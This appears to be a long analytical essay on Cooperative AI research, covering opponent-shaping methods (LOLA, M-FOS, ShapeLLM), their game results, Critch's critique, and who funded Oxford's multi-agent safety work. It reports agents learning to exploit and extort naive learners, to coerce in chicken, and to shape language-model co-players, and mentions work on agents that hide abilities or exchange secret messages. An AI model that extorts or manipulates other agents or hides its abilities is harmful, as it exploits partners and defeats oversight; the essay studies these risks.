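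$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2\big), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is agent 2's next learning step, assuming agent 2 is a naive learner. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ is the direction of change in $\theta^2$ that raises agent 2's reward fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Agent 1 therefore judges its policy by how well it will do after agent 2 has learned from it.

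The size and direction of agent 2's step depend on $\theta^1$, because what pays for agent 2 depends on how agent 1 behaves. Agent 1 can use this. For small steps, the quantity above is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The first term is the naive learner's objective. The second is large when the change agent 2 is about to make also benefits agent 1. Earlier methods predicted the other agent's next step and prepared the best response to it. LOLA also calculates how agent 1 could alter that step.

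Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent's own points in each round are:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

An agent scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. The other agent's choice matters more, because its cooperation always adds two points to the first agent's score. Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its policy consists of five probabilities: the chance that it cooperates in the first round, and the chance that it cooperates after each of the four possible results.

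Naive learners learn to defect because it earns them an extra point. Now suppose that agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If agent 2 defects, it gains one point now but loses two in the next round, when agent 1 defects in return. Future points are discounted by a factor of 0.96 per round in these experiments, so the loss comes to 1.92 points. Defecting now lowers agent 2's total, so its next learning step makes it more cooperative. Agent 1 gains two points each time this leads agent 2 to cooperate where it would have defected. LOLA's second term includes that gain, which a naive learner in agent 1's position would not take into account.

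Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost the same as for constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. These agents could calculate rewards exactly, but when they had to estimate them from sample games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

The results were weaker in the Coin Game, a more complicated test in which two agents move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents could read the other agent's policy directly, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the policy from behaviour, as they usually would in practice, the figure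 fell to about 60 per cent.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which builds on LOLA, concludes that self-interested agents can reach the best outcome for both if they have the right learning rule. The original LOLA results also give reason for concern, because the agent that shaped the other's learning benefited more. A LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54, though both did better than a pair of naive learners. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner" and expected that somebody would find a way to exploit LOLA in turn.

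They had also complained in 2017 that most multi-agent research dealt with fully cooperative settings. If AI agents took part in society without being able to learn reciprocity, they wrote, this "would lead to disastrous outcomes". They were therefore writing about large harms before Cooperative AI had a name, although their introduction does not mention AI safety. The agenda gave this existing work a purpose, but Dafoe and colleagues said little about the connection. They mention "shaping strategies" only briefly, among the open problems in training one agent to teach another.

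### The same skill, used for cooperation or extortion

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022), a paper about correcting this inconsistency, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent acts as though it could shape the other without having to adapt in return.

This can be disastrous in a game of chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which both drivers score 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses a point and the other gains one. If they crash, each loses 100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means they crashed most of the time. After one learning step, a LOLA agent usually tried to make the other swerve by heading straight at it. This worked against most learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, both did it and neither gave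 way.

The four authors, Chris Lu, Timon Willi, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, were all in Oxford's engineering department, and the Cooperative AI Foundation was sponsoring Schroeder de Witt. Their own method, M-FOS, treats the whole course of the other agent's learning as a larger game. A single move in this larger game is a complete run of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each run, the M-FOS agent looks at the policies that both agents used last time and chooses its next policy. After the run, the other agent learns from it in its usual way. M-FOS tries to maximise

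$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\right]$$

where $\theta^1_t$ and $\theta^2_t$ are the two policies in run $t$, and $T$ was 100 in these experiments. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, but M-FOS can accept a poor result early on if this leads the other agent to learn something profitable later. It does not need to know the other agent's learning rule, since it discovers what works by trial and error. In the prisoner's dilemma it could still see the other agent's current policy. In the Coin Game it saw only the other agent's past moves.

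The average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma were as follows.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS cooperates with another M-FOS agent by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, it scores far better than mutual cooperation allows, at the learner's expense. The learner ends up with less than −2, the minimum it would have scored by always defecting. In one set of plots, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between outright defection and a less severe policy, so the learner kept changing its strategy and never found a good reply.

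Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a harder opponent, an agent that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Its policy was close to zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The extortioner plays so that the two players' scores rise and fall together, in a fixed ratio that favours the extortioner. For instance, it might gain three points over the mutual-defection score for each point its partner gains. The partner can refuse only by giving up its own smaller gain, so a partner that maximises only its own score will cooperate.

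These results differed in large part because the agents had different training partners. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training M-FOS against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other leads to reciprocity. Independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start, so to produce reciprocity, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS with naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

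Even with the same partner, the outcome could change with the optimisation method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two general-purpose methods and put the better result in their main comparison. With a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to policies and keeps the most successful, M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is nearly full cooperation. Because the game and the objective were the same in both cases, knowing that an agent can shape others is not enough to predict which result will occur.

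Adding up the players' scores would hide the loss to one of them. Two naive learners total −3.96 points a round, while M-FOS and a naive learner have a higher total of −2.65, but the naive learner does worse against M-FOS than against another naive learner. Dafoe and colleagues treat cooperation as actions that benefit both sides, which rules this case out. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense is harder to classify, because the victim gains something compared with mutual defection.

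These are small games, and the M-FOS agent trained against fresh copies of its opponent many times before the final test. A company could not do that with a rival's private system, though it might with one that anyone can download or query. Shaping also works only if the opponent is still learning.

Lu and colleagues did not present their results as a warning. Their introduction uses the word "catastrophic" to describe mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and does not mention AI safety. As possible future uses, they suggested shaping trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data". Three years later, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of security problems, presented the same experiment as a case study, including the move from tit-for-tat to extortion and defection. This is one of the clearer examples of old work being reframed.

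*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends opponent shaping to agents built on large language models. The researchers present it as the first study of this kind. They made one agent a "shaper" that tries to alter how its co-player learns. Their algorithm, ShapeLLM, is also model-free and uses structured prompts in ordinary language. They report that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. Shaping is therefore not limited to agents whose policies consist of five probabilities. As in the earlier games, an agent could use this influence to teach the other agent or to exploit it.

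### An objection from inside the safety field

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, who had spent two years on a long research agenda about AI and human survival, published scores for how much ten areas of AI research help with existential safety. He used that term to mean preventing AI risks as grave as human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, and called the scores "entirely subjective". His objection applies to some of what Dafoe and colleagues proposed in their paper the following month, though he was not replying to them. They thanked him in the paper for his input.

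His main reason was that companies would probably use this research to deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines" that might endanger society. Progress in the field would then bring that danger sooner. The StarCraft benchmark fits this description well, since drones were among its intended uses.

Critch gave this low score even though he expected most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries to come from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour, and from people underestimating it. He gave the same field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because researchers in it see how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. He gave preference learning, a usual kind of alignment research in which a system learns what people want, only 1 out of 10, again because he expected it to speed up commercial products. He gave 8 to interpretability, the study of how to make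 an AI system's reasoning clear to people, and 7 to computational social choice, which includes the design of voting systems and other ways for a group to decide.

Critch also made an exception that covers much of Cooperative AI. He wrote that the multi-agent projects most likely to help are those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive environments, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines. LOLA and M-FOS come close to that description, at least when they produce reciprocity. Zero-shot coordination meets half of it, because the agents train separately but do not compete. The StarCraft work meets neither condition. Critch's score is therefore a weaker objection to the part of the field that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to expand than to the field as a whole.

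The boundaries between his categories also matter, because some work falls into two of them. A reader pointed out in the discussion that researchers can study learning agents in social dilemmas and then design voting rules or other mechanisms to improve the results. That work belongs to both multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he scores 2 out of 10, and computational social choice, which he scores 7.

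The worry about speed is harder to answer. Readers challenged it when discussing another area that Critch scored low, research on making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. They argued that if companies weigh several qualities when deciding whether to release a system, research that improves one quality will make released systems better in that respect. Critch's argument works best if companies release a system as soon as it meets a fixed standard, because research then only brings the release forward. Experiments with learning agents cannot show which account is closer to the truth.

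Dafoe and colleagues list several possible downsides of their programme, but faster deployment is not one of them. They argue that cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms and protocols, which are hard to change once everybody uses them, so it is better to find good ones before AI systems spread widely. This is a sensible reply to the concern about faster deployment if deployment will happen anyway, but not if the research itself is what makes large fleets of agents practical.

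### When every agent serves its own user

Solving alignment might not be enough to bring about cooperation, according to both the Cooperative AI agenda and Critch, so separate work on cooperation may still be needed. Critch was concerned that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, and said this was about half his motivation for writing.

The games show how agents can fail together even when each does what its own user wants. In the game of chicken, two LOLA agents crashed although each pursued exactly the reward its designers had given it.

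Greater intelligence does not remove every obstacle to cooperation, though it might have prevented the crash. LOLA made a false assumption about its partner, and two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in the same game. Dafoe and colleagues draw on the view in political science that rational parties fail to cooperate for one of two reasons: they lack information that the other side has an incentive to hide, or they cannot make promises and threats that the other side will believe. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players know everything about the game, and each still does better by defecting. To cooperate, they need a way to bind themselves, which intelligence alone does not provide.

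Readers of Critch's post reasonably replied that aligned AI systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements, so alignment would also make cooperation easier. That seems likely, but it relies on the systems being good at negotiation and commitment, the skills Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to develop. The remaining disagreement is over whether those skills will emerge on their own as AI systems become more capable or need dedicated research. Results from two-player games cannot settle that, but they do show that an agent can learn to influence another without any tendency to treat it fairly.

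### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

Critch made an exception for research on cooperation, but he warned that machines that become better at cooperating with each other might do so "at the exclusion of humans", and that people could gradually lose their influence to systems that cooperate better and faster than they do.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss the general form of this danger at length. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, but it can harm everyone else. Criminals cooperate through hidden markets and reputation systems, and students cooperate when they share answers in an exam. Firms can agree to keep prices high, and the agenda cites research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make this more likely even when the firms do not communicate.

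Other harms come from the cooperative skills themselves. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a fair bargain or a weakness to exploit. Learning to tell whether messages are honest also teaches an agent something about how to lie convincingly. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Coercion cannot simply be removed, because some cooperation depends on it. Contracts work partly because courts can punish those who break them, and tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only because it answers defection with defection.

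Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill will do more good than harm, and they offer three arguments. First, cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller, though they say how well this argument holds will depend on the circumstances. Second, improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, just as two chess players who train equally hard keep the same chances of winning, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. Third, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones over the long history of life and human society.

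The opponent-shaping results partly support the second argument and also show where it fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, two M-FOS agents cancel each other's power to exploit and end up cooperating. An M-FOS agent and a naive learner do not, so it matters a great deal that the skill is widely shared. In chicken, two LOLA agents have equal coercive skill, and both lose heavily by using it. Dafoe and colleagues limit the argument mainly to coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. They add that mutual deterrence often restrains destructive coercion, and give nuclear weapons as their example. The LOLA agents in chicken are a small counterexample, since a possible loss of 100 points deterred neither.

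Critch's warning is the concern that the agenda does least to resolve. The agenda's case for optimism depends on cooperative skill being widely distributed, but Critch described a future in which machines have much more of it than people. The first argument fails in that future because the excluded group would be humanity, and harm to humanity could hardly count as a minor side effect. The long history of growing cooperation also gives little reassurance, since it is mostly the history of the groups that came out ahead.

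Dafoe and colleagues respond to these dangers by asking which skills favour cooperation over coercion, and they suggest some candidates. Agreements that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than commitments that one party can make alone, because a threat does not need the victim's consent. Channels that carry only talk may also be fairly safe, since an agent can stop listening if the messages don't benefit it. They also ask whether researchers could build tests for an agent's disposition to coerce, as distinct from its skill at cooperating. None of these safeguards would prevent collusion between machines that all consent to it.

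## Who paid for the work, and whose research changed

In May 2021, five months after the workshop for which Dafoe and colleagues wrote the Cooperative AI agenda, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the new field. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit whose stated concern was "the quality of life of future generations", committed the first $15 million, according to the foundation's launch page.

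The funder has since changed its name twice. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Polaris Ventures*. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the forum's page *Cooperative AI Foundation*, and the Foundation's website now credits the $15 million to it under that name.

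Macroscopic's aims today are closer to AI safety than those in its first public statement. The EA Forum page *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists "existential risks from conflict" first among the problems the funder works on, and gives cooperative AI as an example of a remedy. The idea is presumably that AI systems able to bargain and keep agreements are less likely to end up in destructive fights. It is hard to know how far concern about conflict guided the funder's 2021 commitment, because its statement at the time did not mention it.

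The funder, the agenda and the Oxford researchers are closely connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Dafoe and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, as trustees, and Foerster as an adviser. The Foundation accepts part of the criticism that cooperative skills can do harm. It aims for "differential progress", in which skills that reliably improve everyone's welfare advance faster than skills that are just as useful for deception or threats.

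### The grant that paid for FLAIR's first postdoc

The Cooperative AI Foundation made one of its first grants to Oxford. The Foundation reports the amount as £166,370 in its grants list and $200,000 on its *Announcements* page, figures that match at about $1.20 to the pound. The money let Foerster hire Schroeder de Witt and so build up his new lab faster.

The Foundation described the work in ordinary technical terms, and mentioned neither safety nor catastrophe in its announcement or its later summary in the grants list. In the announcement, it introduced Schroeder de Witt as a specialist in multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction who also did research related to climate policy. In the summary, it said that FLAIR studies agents that take account of how others learn, and perhaps influence it, in order to cooperate better.

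The Foundation did use such language elsewhere in the same list. It says that a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, to which it gave $500,000, is trying to understand how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". Foerster and Schroeder de Witt apparently did not have to present their research as disaster prevention to win the Foundation's support, although a private proposal may have said more than the public summary.

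The grant also left them free to do research with no obvious cooperative use. M-FOS, the method that learned to extort points from its partners, appeared in 2022, while the Foundation was paying for Schroeder de Witt's post.

### Later and larger awards

Foerster's next big grant, from the European Research Council (ERC), was more than ten times the size of the Foundation's. The ERC accepts proposals in every scientific field and judges them only on excellence. The University of Oxford's *ERC Starter grant to fund development of foundational machine learning algorithms* describes research on machines that work smoothly with people in traffic, warehouses and service jobs. The university presented this as a way for AI to help workers rather than replace them, and did not mention safety or catastrophic risk.

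Schroeder de Witt's later awards have been mostly for security. In 2024 he won a fellowship for research useful to the intelligence services. University of Oxford's *UK Intelligence Community Postdoc award will help researcher detect AI-generated media* describes the work as unclassified basic research with an adviser from the intelligence community. In 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering, a British professional body, gave him a research fellowship. Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave him another that year through its AI2050 programme. In 2026 he received an Open Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder.

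The Oxford Witt Lab lists the EPSRC award as £2.26 million over five years, and University of Oxford's *Two EPSRC Open Fellowships awarded to Oxford engineers* gives "approximately £2.3m". The lab also lists the AI2050 fellowship as $500,000. Schmidt Sciences published only a total for that year, which Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) reports as more than $18 million for 28 people. The lab's figure is plausible, because 21 early-career awards of $500,000 would leave a little over $1 million for each of the seven senior fellows. Neither Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Fellowships 2025* nor University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineering researcher honoured with Royal Academy of Engineering Fellowship* gives an amount for the academy's fellowship.

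The table also includes two grants for comparison, one to Torr and one to Thomas Morstyn, an Oxford engineer who works on power systems and was not an author of either benchmark. Morstyn's grant came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder (University of Oxford, 2025).

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose, with wording from the announcement |
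|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt | Cooperative AI Foundation | £166,370 | "Machine Learning in Multi-Agent Settings"; FLAIR's first postdoc |
| 2023 | Foerster | ERC | €2.3m over five years | Algorithms for "human-AI coordination" |
| 2024 | Schroeder de Witt | Government Office for Science | Not stated | Detecting AI-generated media and "hidden messages" |
| April 2025 | Morstyn | ARIA | Not stated | Multi-agent learning for power networks, with "rigorous safety specifications" |
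| 2025 | Schroeder de Witt | Royal Academy of Engineering | Not stated | Founding "a new discipline of multi-agent security" |
| November 2025 | Schroeder de Witt | Schmidt Sciences | $500,000 over three years | Hidden messages and "invisible attacks" between AI agents |
| November 2025 | Torr | Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | A "digital co-historian" |
| 2026 | Schroeder de Witt | EPSRC | About £2.3m over five years | "Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI" |

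The two largest sums came from public science funders, not from philanthropists worried about advanced AI. According to his University of Oxford profile, Schroeder de Witt has raised over £3.5 million as the sole lead researcher, and the EPSRC fellowship accounts for nearly two thirds of that. The Foundation's grant was smaller, but it came early and paid for the post from which he went on to build his own group.

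He has had other support from funders interested in AI safety. A Schmidt Sciences profile lists Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, but does not give the dates or amounts of their grants.

### Did the money come before the change?

Funders can change a field by funding people who already want to do a certain kind of work, by steering researchers to new topics, or by leading researchers to describe the same work differently. All three can produce the same list of grants, but each leaves different evidence.

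The clearest evidence is that funders chose particular researchers. Schmidt Sciences fills its AI2050 fellowships by closed nomination, according to its *Fellows Community*. The Cooperative AI Foundation was not yet taking general applications when it announced its 2021 grant to Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford. Foerster had already warned in 2017 about AI agents that cannot learn reciprocity.

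Schroeder de Witt's interests also predate the Foundation's money. According to the Foresight Institute, he won a prize from a climate research community in 2019 for combining multi-agent learning with solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. He was therefore already applying these methods to a global problem, though not to AI safety. The Foundation's summary of the FLAIR grant includes combining multi-agent learning with agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. He had worked with such models before he arrived, so this topic probably came from him rather than the funder.

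The timing also makes it unlikely that the large security awards started his move into security. He gave a talk called "Multi-Agent Security" in January 2024, and the following month he was a visiting researcher at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The Royal Academy of Engineering and Schmidt Sciences fellowships came in 2025, and the EPSRC award in 2026.

Money may still have influenced him. Researchers know what funders are looking for and may change direction before they apply. The grants from Open Philanthropy and the Foresight Institute could also have come earlier. But the dates do show that the biggest awards helped him continue and expand his security research after he had begun it.

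Steering is harder to detect, because one research programme can have several honest descriptions. All four of Schroeder de Witt's awards since 2024 involve finding hidden information. For the Royal Academy of Engineering, the examples are deepfakes, misinformation and financial fraud, and the partners include Adobe and the BBC. For Schmidt Sciences, the examples are AI agents that conceal their abilities or secretly exchange messages. The EPSRC project, *Foundations of Systemic Alignment and Introspection for Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI*, deals with hidden abilities and weaknesses of whole systems.

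The university says the last three awards pay for distinct parts of his research. If so, each funder may have steered him a little by paying for the part it cared about. He might also have done much the same work under any of the three descriptions. The papers from the fellowships will be better evidence on this than the announcements.

Money also changes a field by adding people to it. Schroeder de Witt's recent awards will together pay for four postdoctoral researchers in AI safety and security. The younger researchers coming in include Chandler Smith, a doctoral student supervised by Schroeder de Witt and Torr. According to Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith*, he came to Oxford from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He holds a Cooperative AI scholarship and also works for the Foundation as an analyst. Smith was already working on safety when he arrived, so he did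 not have to switch to it from StarCraft. Enough recruits like him would change the group's research even if none of the older members changed their minds.

### Four authors who lead groups at Oxford

Whiteson, Torr, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, four of the StarCraft benchmark paper's ten authors, now lead research groups at Oxford. Their research has since gone in different directions.

Schroeder de Witt's research has changed most. His university profile now lists multi-agent reinforcement learning under prior work and gives multi-agent security as his focus. He describes his lab as "goal-driven and method-agnostic", with reinforcement learning as one of several tools, alongside cryptography and game theory. The lab still works on making agents more capable, building selected abilities that include coordination and reasoning among several agents, on the grounds that judging the risks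 of systems requires understanding what they can do. Critch's worry about speeding up the technology applies to this work as it did to the older research.

Torr received money from the same Schmidt Sciences programme in the same year. He is using his senior fellowship to build an AI system that helps historians test competing explanations of past events, which he called "my dream project". The programme probably would not have paid for this if it had been pushing its fellows towards AI safety. It seems instead to have let two established researchers do what each wanted.

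Even so, Torr's interests have broadened. Oxford Sparks lists AI safety among them, alongside computer vision, AI for science and systems of agents. St Catherine's College's *Catz Academics Awarded Prestigious AI Fellowship* says the award recognises his efforts in "promoting AI safety". But the project is about history, so anyone who read only that sentence would misunderstand what the money is for.

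Foerster has added safety to his research without giving up his earlier subjects. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative says his lab now develops "safe and scalable" learning methods, which combine training on large amounts of data with reinforcement learning and search, and also studies the foundations of multi-agent learning. Since the ERC grant, he has won awards from JPMorgan for work on AI in finance and from Amazon for work on large language models.

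Whiteson's research shows the least sign of change. His group's website presents him as a reinforcement learning researcher, though a website is weak evidence of what a group has published. He also took a post at Waymo while remaining at Oxford. Self-driving cars raise many safety questions, but the industry was trying to prevent crashes long before anyone proposed Cooperative AI, and a researcher can work on that problem without taking up the wider concerns of the AI safety field.

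These four group leaders are not a representative sample of the paper's authors, since those who moved to companies or other universities may have taken up safety more or less often. The four careers therefore don't show what share of authors changed course, but they are evidence against the idea that the benchmark led naturally to safety research. Schroeder de Witt and Foerster were both Whiteson's students, and both moved further towards safety than he did.

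### One word in two biographies

Universities and funders also influence how researchers describe work they have already done. Foerster's biography at the AI Governance Initiative includes the word "safe", which is missing from his biography at the engineering department. The Initiative's version was written at least two years later and for different readers, and either difference could explain why the word appears there.

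The engineering department's online announcement of his ERC grant helps to separate the two explanations. The newer biography dates the grant to 2023, so the announcement is closer in time to that biography than to the old one. It too describes zero-shot coordination and the research that follows from it, but without using the word "safe". This suggests that the readers mattered more than the date. The evidence is not conclusive, because the newer biography also mentions awards he won after the ERC grant and may have been written much later than the announcement.

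In 2026 the department's announcement of the EPSRC award described Schroeder de Witt's research as "agentic safety and security", so the department has no general objection to the language of safety. More likely, people writing for a governance institute stress the side of a researcher's work that matters to governance, just as they would adapt a description for any other audience.

This evidence doesn't establish Foerster's motives. He may not have chosen the word, and someone who sincerely considered coordination a safety problem would write the same sentence as someone who wanted to please the institute. He gave reasons for the connection in his 2023 podcast interview, so the word was not empty. But the research was finished before either biography appeared, so the new description did not change its results.

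"Safety" has a much narrower meaning in Morstyn's project, where agents would control devices on an electricity network. Network operators have been unwilling to use multi-agent learning without guarantees that it will behave safely. His team is writing precise safety requirements and building test problems and software to check whether learning methods meet them. The 2019 StarCraft paper mentioned energy distribution as a possible use of multi-agent learning. A funder is now paying to make that kind of application safe, which doesn't require anyone involved to believe that AI threatens humanity.

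### A funder that tries to exclude relabelled work

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA invited proposals for up to $10 million of research on the safety of interacting AI agents, with support from Google's charitable arm. The partners expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026, according to the Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The money comes far too late to explain why anyone at Oxford took up safety, but the call's rules are explicit about what now counts as safety research.

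The partners want to study large numbers of agents that belong to different people or companies. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time and so miss behaviour that appears only in groups. Projects can last one or two years and receive up to $1 million each. Applicants must also show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

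Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes many kinds of project, including any whose main result is a system that performs better at some task and whose safety analysis is secondary or comes afterwards. Such projects are out of scope "regardless of framing". The partners evidently expected some applicants to add a safety argument to research they already wanted to do.

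Most of the older Oxford research would fail these rules. The StarCraft benchmark was meant for cases where one user sets the whole team's goal, but the partners exclude solutions that rely on one party controlling every agent. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning make agents better at cooperating, but their developers tested the agents in pairs, and the partners want evidence about whole systems. LOLA and M-FOS agents play small repeated games, which the partners call toy systems and accept only with a credible plan for extending the results to language-model agents that have tools and lasting memory.

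A researcher who wanted this money would therefore have to run new experiments, not just write a new introduction to the old ones. In this respect the call is a clear case of a funder steering topics. Foresight Institute draws the line differently, and its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security includes among its examples of past grants game environments intended for "both safety and capabilities research".

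ARIA has a larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, which provides nearly £50 million for research on how AI agents can deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects in the part of the programme that builds tools. None of their leaders gives an Oxford affiliation, although Oxford researchers helped to make the subject prominent.

They also influenced what the funders ask for. The partners in the $10 million call say three works inspired it, including *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Foerster led the section on miscoordination in that report, and the report's first author, Lewis Hammond, is the Foundation's research director. The partners also cite a 2026 paper by Foerster and colleagues as an example of the research they want on dividing tasks between agents with different owners.

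## What changed when the agents became language models

The partners in the $10 million call want evidence about agents built from large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast collection of human writing to predict text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and, for "reasoning" models, to work through a problem in writing before answering. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that describes a situation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses and reports the result.

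Such an agent has little in common with the ones that played StarCraft and Hanabi in 2019.

| | Trained game agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where its behaviour comes from | Reward in one game, often over billions of steps | Human text, further training and the instructions for the task |
| How it communicates | Through the game's own moves, such as a hint about red | Sentences, program code and files |
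| Human conventions | None, unless the designers add human data | Many, which it picks up from text |
| What it can do outside the game | Nothing | Search the web, run code or send messages, if a developer supplies the tools |
| Usual partners | Copies of itself or agents that trained alongside it | Copies, other companies' models, people and strangers' agents |

The lack of a shared language is much less of a problem for language models. Zero-shot coordination rules out shared labels, but even models from rival companies have plenty in common because they learn from human writing. The models can also announce their plans, which the rules of Hanabi forbid.

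Agents that share a language still have to work out what a partner knows and why it chose a particular message. A common language also doesn't remove conflicts of interest, so two agents bargaining for different users can still mislead each other.

Tools and open networks bring new problems. At worst, a Hanabi agent can lose its team a game, but an agent with a browser can spend its user's money and may deal with agents that nobody chose as its partners. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) cite OpenAI's Operator, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as one reason to study the safety of multi-agent systems.

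### Hanabi with stand-ins for people

In 2025 Foerster's lab, FLAIR, tested both kinds of agent with the same partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well AI agents play Hanabi with people. (This is Ravi Hammond, not Lewis Hammond of the multi-agent risks report.) Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so the researchers built four programs that play like people, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

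They started with records of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a large collection of strategies that people learn and combine. The researchers first trained a network to predict a person's next move. By itself, the network played poorly, and teams of three copies scored zero in about 71 per cent of their games. Networks trained to imitate people tend to fail in positions missing from the human records.

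The researchers then improved the imitation with reinforcement learning, using the objective

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{game}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}\big)$$

Training minimises this quantity. The first term rewards good play. The second measures how far the new policy $\pi_\theta$ is from the imitation's choices, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that distance. For the first term they used IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, citing a 2020 paper on the StarCraft benchmark by Schroeder de Witt, Torr, Whiteson and others. So a technique from the older Oxford research helped to produce the human-like partners. After this training, three-player teams scored zero in only 0.27 per cent of games.

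The finished programs predicted a person's move 63 per cent of the time in two-player games and 43 or 44 per cent in three-player games. Exact matches are hard to achieve because a Hanabi player often has several sensible moves. The programs also gave hints about as often as people did.

Anyone who enters the challenge registers the experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games with the human-like programs, which the organisers do not release. Entrants can train on 3,079 of the human games. Dizdarević and colleagues published these average scores to start the leaderboard:

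| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Agent trained to partner a small-data imitation | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-like program built from the released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions explained | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the game state only | 5.43 | 14.38 |

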